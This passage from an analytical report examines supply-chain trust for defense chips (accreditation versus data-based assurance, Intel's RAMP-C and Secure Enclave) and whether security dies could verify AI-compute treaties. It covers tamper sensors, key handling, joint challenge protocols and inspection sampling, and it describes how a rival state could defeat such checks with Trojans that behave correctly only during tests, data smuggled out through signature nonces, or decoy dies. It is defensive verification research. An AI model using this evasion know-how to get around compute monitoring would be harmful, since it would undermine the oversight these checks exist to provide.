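Under the new guide, programs must still use accredited suppliers and processes unless they request a waiver, according to *Beyond Trusted*, an article by Rambus. The laboratories recommend extra checks on any work done outside the accredited process. Rambus sells security circuits and would gain from stricter requirements, so its enthusiasm for the guide warrants some skepticism, but its account is consistent with the panel's advice to combine the two methods.

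### Trusting people or trusting data

In Coleman's comparison, the Trusted Foundry Program relies on trusting humans and quantifiable assurance on trusting data.

Accreditation has a longer record than data analysis and, unlike data analysis, can control who sees a classified design. It also works in older factories with little automation, where there are few electronic records to analyze. Independent assessors work alongside the supplier and can ask about things that no data file would contain. The case for accreditation is strong for a buyer whose greatest fear is a leaked design.

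The weakness of accreditation is that it relies on clearances, which only predict how people will behave. The panel calls it reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared staff have not sabotaged production. Accreditation also limits the choice of factory. Leading commercial factories are highly automated, and the panel thought that adding cleared overseers to them would cost a lot and achieve little.

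The first argument for measurement is access to the newest chips. The companies that make them will not reorganize their factories for a customer as small as the Pentagon, but asking them for data they already collect is a smaller request. Measurement can also cover the whole process from design onward, whereas the Trusted Foundry Program concentrates on fabrication. If reviewers keep the data, they can repeat an analysis years later when a new kind of attack comes to light.

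Measurement only partly replaces trust in the factory's staff, because the factory produces the data. The records can expose sabotage by one dishonest technician, who may not be able to change every related record. But a company that wanted to deceive its customer could falsify the records consistently or send those of a different batch. To detect this, reviewers would need other evidence, such as on-site inspections or destructive examination of sample chips. The method also depends on the factory's willingness to share trade secrets.

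In its instructions for the review, Congress expressed concern that the Pentagon was demanding too much of quantifiable assurance, the new method. The department had said it could not plan a transition until someone had "proven" that the method protects at least as well as the Trusted Foundry Program. That standard is fair in principle, but nobody had proved how well the older program prevents tampering either. The panel recommended using both, with accreditation mainly for secrecy and measurement mainly for detecting changes. That seems right for the Pentagon, which can choose the mixture and accept the consequences.

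### Intel and the preference for domestic production

The Pentagon's largest recent commitments have gone to Intel, a commercial company with factories in the United States. Under RAMP-C, the commercial branch of RAMP, Intel opened its advanced 18A process to defense customers. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes the goal as using state-of-the-art chips securely without depending on a closed security factory.

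RAMP-C ended in July 2026. ExecutiveBiz's *Intel Foundry Wraps Up RAMP-C, Turns to Secure Enclave for Defense Chips* describes three phases, in which Intel prepared the process and its design tools, brought in early customers, and then made and tested defense prototypes. Two smaller defense suppliers, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, had joined in January 2025. Commercial chip designers also took part, including NVIDIA, which ran test chips on Intel's 18A process, according to James (2026) in *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot*.

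Intel says the prototypes show that it is ready to manufacture at scale. They are reasonable evidence that outside companies can design for the process, but test chips provide little evidence about yield or price in regular production. The public accounts include no security test results.

The next step is Secure Enclave, a $3 billion program that the Pentagon and the Commerce Department announced in September 2024. It pays for improvements to Intel's commercial factories and is meant to supply the government with advanced chips in production quantities. Secure Enclave also draws on SHIP, so Intel could both make a chip and package it with other chips, which would leave fewer outsiders able to notice a problem.

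The Department of Defense says it wants its trusted-chip program to rely less on sole-source factories and to favor US-based suppliers. These aims conflict for leading-edge chips, because few companies can make them anywhere and fewer do so in the United States. If Secure Enclave succeeds, the department will have a domestic source of advanced chips but may again depend heavily on one company's business decisions, as it did with IBM.

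Coleman's panel had suggested a wider market. If the government standardized its security overlays, suppliers in allied places such as Europe, Japan and Taiwan could also offer them, which would reduce dependence on any one firm. Measurement makes such a market more feasible because it does not require a factory staffed by Americans with security clearances. But the market would still be limited to allies. After two decades of trying to reduce how much it must trust suppliers, the Pentagon puts its largest sums into factories on US territory, where it can send assessors and enforce US law.

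## What carries over to AI accelerators under a treaty

Since 2025, researchers have published several detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements through hardware. Most include a security component, but they differ on whether it belongs inside the accelerator's package.

### What recent proposals require

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which encloses the AI chip and a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof casing. Its purpose, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is "trustworthy, privacy-preserving verification and enforcement". Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want the device to be "internationally trustworthy". They doubt that existing commercial security designs would qualify, because chip companies rush products to market and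 design for weaker attackers than a rival state.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers features inside AI chips as well as separate devices attached to them. An AI chip would need secure boot, which lets it run only approved system software, and a private key that the owner could not read or overwrite without leaving evidence. Designs for the separate devices should be "as simple as possible, mutually vetted, open-source, and perhaps jointly developed". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends "a dedicated hardware security module" for signing messages, and estimates that tamper-evident chips are one to five years away.

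The closest match to the defense designs is a chiplet that monitors traffic between the processor and its high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory in the same package. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) mentions such chiplets among earlier proposals but instead describes a gateway device that taps the data center's network. The device captures the traffic for later checking, so the rival states need not trust the same processor.

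Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most, such as counting operations on the chip, are the least mature. Security circuits can take up little chip area. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the processor, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use fewer than 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. Delay is a more serious obstacle than chip area. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature.

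*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight treaty proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include on-chip verification mechanisms.

### Agreements and bills so far

No public agreement between states appears to require a security component in AI chips. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The official passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain no commitment on hardware. In them, Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November.

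The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, comes closer to requiring hardware. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee approved it. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. A security die could meet that requirement, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill's definition also covers software and periodic audits.

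In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to add the bill to the annual defense act. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA told him privately that it could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Even if Foster is right, a seller's ability to track its own exports is little evidence that a rival would accept the tracking device.

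### Authentication and certification

Arms-control specialists have worked on that problem for decades. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* starts from the premise that a verification system "needs to be trusted by both parties". The inspecting state and the host state need different kinds of assurance, and Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, defines them in a talk he gave in Beijing:

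- **Authentication** gives the inspecting state confidence that the reported result is true.
- **Certification** gives the host state confidence that its sensitive information remains secure.

In practice the host must also confirm that the equipment is safe, so certification covers sabotage as well as spying. Chip engineers use "authentication" to mean checking one device's identity, which is only part of what arms inspectors mean by the word. SHIELD's challenge-response test provides authentication only in the engineers' sense.

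The two kinds of assurance conflict because each state would like to be the last to handle the equipment. If the inspectors bring a device, the host may suspect that it hides a transmitter. If the host supplies it, the inspectors may suspect that it always shows a pass. One remedy is to build several copies of the device and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

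Devices are harder to inspect after use. One that has measured a warhead may contain secrets, so the host will be reluctant to let it leave. A security die that has monitored a processor training a secret model would pose the same problem.

For nuclear material, the usual solution is an information barrier, which Tolk (2007) describes as technology and procedures that keep classified information from the inspectors while assuring them of an accurate result. Russian and American laboratories cooperated on one such system, AVNG, which measured plutonium. A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov built it and demonstrated it to an audience from both countries in June 2009.

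AVNG's secure mode measured objects whose details were classified and showed only red or green lights. Its open mode measured unclassified plutonium and displayed all the data, so inspectors could see that the detectors worked. The demonstration is good evidence that rivals can develop verification equipment together, but weaker evidence that the equipment would withstand a determined attempt to cheat.

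A security die could have similar modes. In the open mode, the two states could run a training job with no secrets in it and compare the die's full log with what the processor had done. A Trojan could defeat this check by detecting the open mode and behaving correctly only then.

### An accelerator from state A in state B

Suppose a company in state A designs an accelerator and a security die. Companies in a third country, C, manufacture both and package them together. State B buys 100,000 of the accelerators and agrees not to use them for certain large training runs. The die has to identify each accelerator, record tampering, and log enough of the processor's activity to reveal a prohibited run.

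B has the most to fear from the designer, because the die is wired to a processor that handles B's models. A could also hide malicious functions in the accelerator itself, a risk B already takes when it buys A's chips. But the die is supposed to send messages to A, so a leak through it would be harder to notice. A trusts its own designers, but if it publishes the design for B to review, B's engineers can also search it for weaknesses.

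Design work continues after delivery through firmware updates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a hardware designer can usually authorize these updates. If A kept that power, it could change the die's behavior after B had approved the die. If B could veto updates, it could block the fix for a flaw it was exploiting.

A and B could both distrust the die factory in C. C might depend on A for defense and on B for trade, so each could suspect the other of pressuring C. A would fear a die that fails to detect violations, and B would fear one that leaks information. Overproduction would worry A less than it worried DARPA, because B already has 100,000 genuine dies to practice attacks on.

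A shared key, as in SHIELD, would make the key loader a problem for both states. If A had copies of the keys, it could fabricate evidence that B had cheated, and B could dismiss genuine evidence as fabricated. It would be better for each die to generate its own private key and release only the public one. Ansari notes that the H100's keys are instead fused onto the chip at manufacture, which leaves both states dependent on whoever controls that step. Adding secrets after manufacture, as the Pentagon's GPS program did, would only shift this dependence to whoever adds them.

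A's main fear is that the assembler will install a genuine die as a decoy, with its wires leading nowhere or to a circuit that plays back innocent traffic. B would fear an extra component, such as a hidden antenna. B could X-ray every package to look for one, but a dose large enough for a detailed image would also trigger a radiation sensor like Draper's. The two states would have to agree on the X-rays in advance and arm the sensors only after the imaging.

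If state A operated the database, state B would fear false accusations. A could also use the times and places of the checks to map B's computing sites. If B operated it, A would fear that fakes would pass. Each state could instead keep its own copy of the public keys and check the signed answers itself, and the two could repeat any disputed test together.

The example covers only half of a reciprocal treaty. B would also want to verify how A uses its own accelerators, but A would have designed the die that monitors them, so B would have no reason to trust the die's reports.

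### A die from A compared with a joint die

B could accept A's die but try to contain it by limiting its communications. It would still have to deal with hidden messages in ordinary challenges and answers. A challenge looks random, so A could choose one particular 128-bit value as a secret command to shut down the accelerator. B could prevent this by insisting that both states contribute to each challenge:

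c = H(a, b),

where a is A's random number, b is B's, and H is a hash function. A first sends a hash of a, which commits it to that number without revealing it. B then sends b, and A reveals a. Neither state can choose c alone.

The answers could also carry secrets. Many signature methods use a fresh random number in each signature, and a dishonest die could choose that number to smuggle out about 256 bits to someone who knew its private key. At one answer per second, copying a one-terabyte model this way would take about 990 years:

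8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 256 bits per second ≈ 3.1 × 10^10 seconds.

A 256-bit encryption key would fit in a single answer, so B could insist on a signature method that allows only one valid answer to each challenge. None of this would stop a switch that acts on a fixed date, so B would still need to inspect the design.

A jointly designed die gives B a say from the beginning. Aarne and Petrie argue that engineers from both sides should justify each design choice, so that a choice with no good technical reason stands out. They cite long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards as an example of why reviewing a finished design may not satisfy a rival.

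They also propose joint oversight of production. Each major bloc would have a representative at every facility. Factory machines would need an international body's permission to make any other design, and finished processors would go to randomly chosen test laboratories. About one device in 1,000 would be examined in detail.

| | Die issued by A | Joint die |
|---|---|---|
| Who could hide a function in the design | A | Either state, but only past the other's reviewers |
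| Firmware updates | A approves them | Both states approve them |
| Authentication for A | Mostly from A's own suppliers | From joint oversight and A's own tests |
| Certification for B | From inspecting samples and limiting communications | From design work, joint oversight and B's own tests |
| Use on A's own accelerators | B would not accept it | Possible |
| Main disadvantage | One-sided | Slow to negotiate and develop |

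Sampling one device in 1,000 works better against a large fraud than a small one. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would include at least one of them about 63% of the time. A single compromised device would escape examination 99.9% of the time, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

States that cannot agree on a single die could use two, one from each bloc, and lock the accelerator whenever the outputs differ. This would block a secret command that only one die obeys. But either bloc could then disable the accelerator by making its own die disagree, and both blocs would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. Using two dies would also cost more. Aarne and Petrie give the example of security rising from 5% to 10% of the device's cost. A joint die seems the better choice if the states can cooperate long enough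 to finish it.

### Which defense findings apply

| Finding | Does it carry over? | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Small-die insertion | In part | A way to read the die beneath cooling equipment |
| Identity checks | In part | Public keys and protection against relayed answers |
| Tamper records | In part | Tests on hot, working chips against a well-funded attacker |
| Mixed-source assembly | Yes | The packaging company's cooperation |
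| Monitoring | No | A working prototype at accelerator speeds |
| Inspection | In part | A small die and an agreed design |
| Supplier accreditation | No | Oversight by both states |

**Mixed-source assembly** carries over most directly, because relations between the states don't affect whether the dies stay connected. Intel's SHIP package passed its stress tests with another company's converter in it, and commercial lines already join processors and memory from different suppliers. An accelerator would need a new layout and new tests, but both are familiar engineering work.

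**Inserting a small die** would be easier in some ways than it was for SHIELD. The H100's processor die covers about 800 square millimeters, so a security die of one square millimeter would hardly affect the package's size. The security die would have 100 times the area of a SHIELD dielet and be much easier to handle. SHIELD's radio link is less suitable, because the reader has to be very close and the metal cooling plate on an accelerator would get in the way. A wired connection would solve this, but the security die would lose the independence from its host that the dielet had.

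**Identity checks** with public keys are as sound between rivals as between friends, provided nobody has extracted a key. A relayed answer is a bigger concern when the chip's owner may be cheating. The speed of light limits how far away the responding die can be:

maximum distance = 300,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2.

An answer that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from no more than 300 kilometers away. SRI's one-second check would allow 150,000 kilometers, which covers the entire planet. Ansari describes such location checks using several dozen reference servers and cites an estimate of less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. But a correct location doesn't establish what the host is computing.

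**Tamper records** fit the standard Ansari recommends, "tamper-evident assurance" similar to that of nuclear inspections, because the inspector has to detect an attack but not prevent it. False alarms would be more serious than in SHIELD because each could become a diplomatic accusation. Across 100,000 accelerators, a sensor that wrongly registered tampering in one chip per 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms. The defense programs published no false-alarm rate for their sensors.

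**Monitoring** is the job a treaty needs most but has the weakest precedents. The academic designs monitored simple processors, and the stacked connection that Valamehr and colleagues considered would carry 256 gigabytes per second, while links between an AI chip and its memory carry terabytes per second. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the data from one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so the device would have to keep random samples or analyze the data immediately. Researchers also have no complete method for proving from such data that a cluster ran only the declared program. The idea of a separate monitor is still useful, but the defense-related tests give no reason to expect it to work on an accelerator.

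**Inspection** has an advantage under a treaty because each state can examine random samples in its own laboratory without trusting the other's. The same images can support both authentication and certification. To save time, a laboratory could strip several copies of the die to different depths and image them in parallel. The limits that Dorschel and colleagues found, such as look-alike cells, also apply. The methods are promising for a small die made on an older process but are unlikely to be enough to verify the accelerator itself.

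Supplier accreditation depends on the supplier belonging to one side. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests the Pentagon's Trusted Foundry Program as a possible source of hardware that the inspecting state would trust. That could help the United States with authentication, but it would not help the other state with certification, and a rival would probably count Pentagon approval against a factory. Access to factory records, as in quantifiable assurance, carries over better if both states can see the records and visit the factory.

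### What is different about a large accelerator package

The H100 can use up to 700 watts, 14 million times the power budget of a SHIELD dielet. A security die would spend years beside this hot processor, which could drain the stored charge that Draper's sensors rely on. Draper's published oven test did not simulate years of operation. Designers could place the sensor farther from the processor, use a different sensing method, or correct the reading for recorded temperature. Each option would need testing, and the owner could deliberately run the chip hot to make the record harder to interpret.

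The best packaging lines are also scarce. Koopmanschap and Barten write that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging for leading accelerators and has no rival of comparable scale or yield. Inspectors would therefore have few places to watch, but any slowdown would be expensive. If an extra assembly step reduced output by 1% on a line making 2 million accelerators a year, the line would make 20,000 fewer, worth $600 million at $30,000 each. A separate secure facility like those in the Pentagon's programs could handle a trial, but probably not the whole supply.

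One faulty die can ruin a whole package, so the manufacturer would test the security die before packaging, and both states would want to watch those tests. Mounting the security component outside the package would avoid most of this loss because a technician could replace a faulty one, but it would also let someone trying to cheat replace the component.

Failures in service create a harder choice. If 1% of the dies in B's 100,000 accelerators stopped responding each year, 1,000 failures would need an explanation. A rule that shuts down any accelerator whose die fails would cost B $30 million a year in hardware at the same price. Without such a rule, B could deliberately disable dies and report them as faulty. The treaty could allow a limited number of failures and require B to keep the failed packages for joint examination.

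Above all, the owner may be the adversary. A counterfeiter facing SHIELD had to make a profit on each chip, whereas B could destroy hundreds of accelerators while learning to alter one without leaving a trace. B also controls the electricity, cooling and network for the rest. Inspectors should therefore choose chips at random and give little notice. Rehman makes a similar point about the Chip Security Act, which lists inspections as one option but describes them only as "periodic". Predictable visits could give an owner time to move incriminating equipment.

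### How much weight the precedents can bear

The best argument for the precedents is that a security die could be useful without being unbreakable, because the violations a treaty would try to prevent are large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on thousands of AI chips running for months. Suppose B had to tamper with 10,000 of its 100,000 accelerators to hide a prohibited run. If inspectors examined 30 at random, they would have about a 96% chance of including at least one altered chip. Even if they recognized tampering in only half of the altered chips they examined, they would have about a 79% chance of catching at least one.

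A treaty die could also avoid many of SHIELD's compromises. It could be larger, use public keys, and come from an older factory whose products both states can examine. SHIP shows that a commercial company can add an outside supplier's die to a powerful processor, and AVNG shows that rival states can work together on measuring equipment. On this view, most of the remaining work is development and negotiation.

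The best argument against the precedents is that B might find a flaw in the die's circuit and exploit it without opening the package, which random inspections would not detect. The same flaw would exist in all 100,000 dies. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing the accelerators would cost $3 billion. SHIELD and SHIP published no tests in which a well-funded team tried to find such a flaw, so their working prototypes do not show that a die would withstand this attack.

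Another problem is that security dies in new packages would not cover existing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. External devices could monitor some of the chips with known owners sooner, which weakens the case for making a security die the first step.

The case for using a jointly designed die to identify accelerators and record physical tampering is convincing, provided independent teams try to break it before the treaty depends on it. For a die that monitors computation, the case against is stronger, because no close precedent shows that it would work or that the host would accept it. Inspectors would need other evidence of what the chips were doing, such as network records or repeated runs of declared work.

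If the states did not trust any of the monitoring, they could still agree to turn the accelerators off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, in which inspectors from the rival state confirm that the hardware has no power. The inspectors would not need a security die to do this, but the owner could not use its accelerators even for permitted work.
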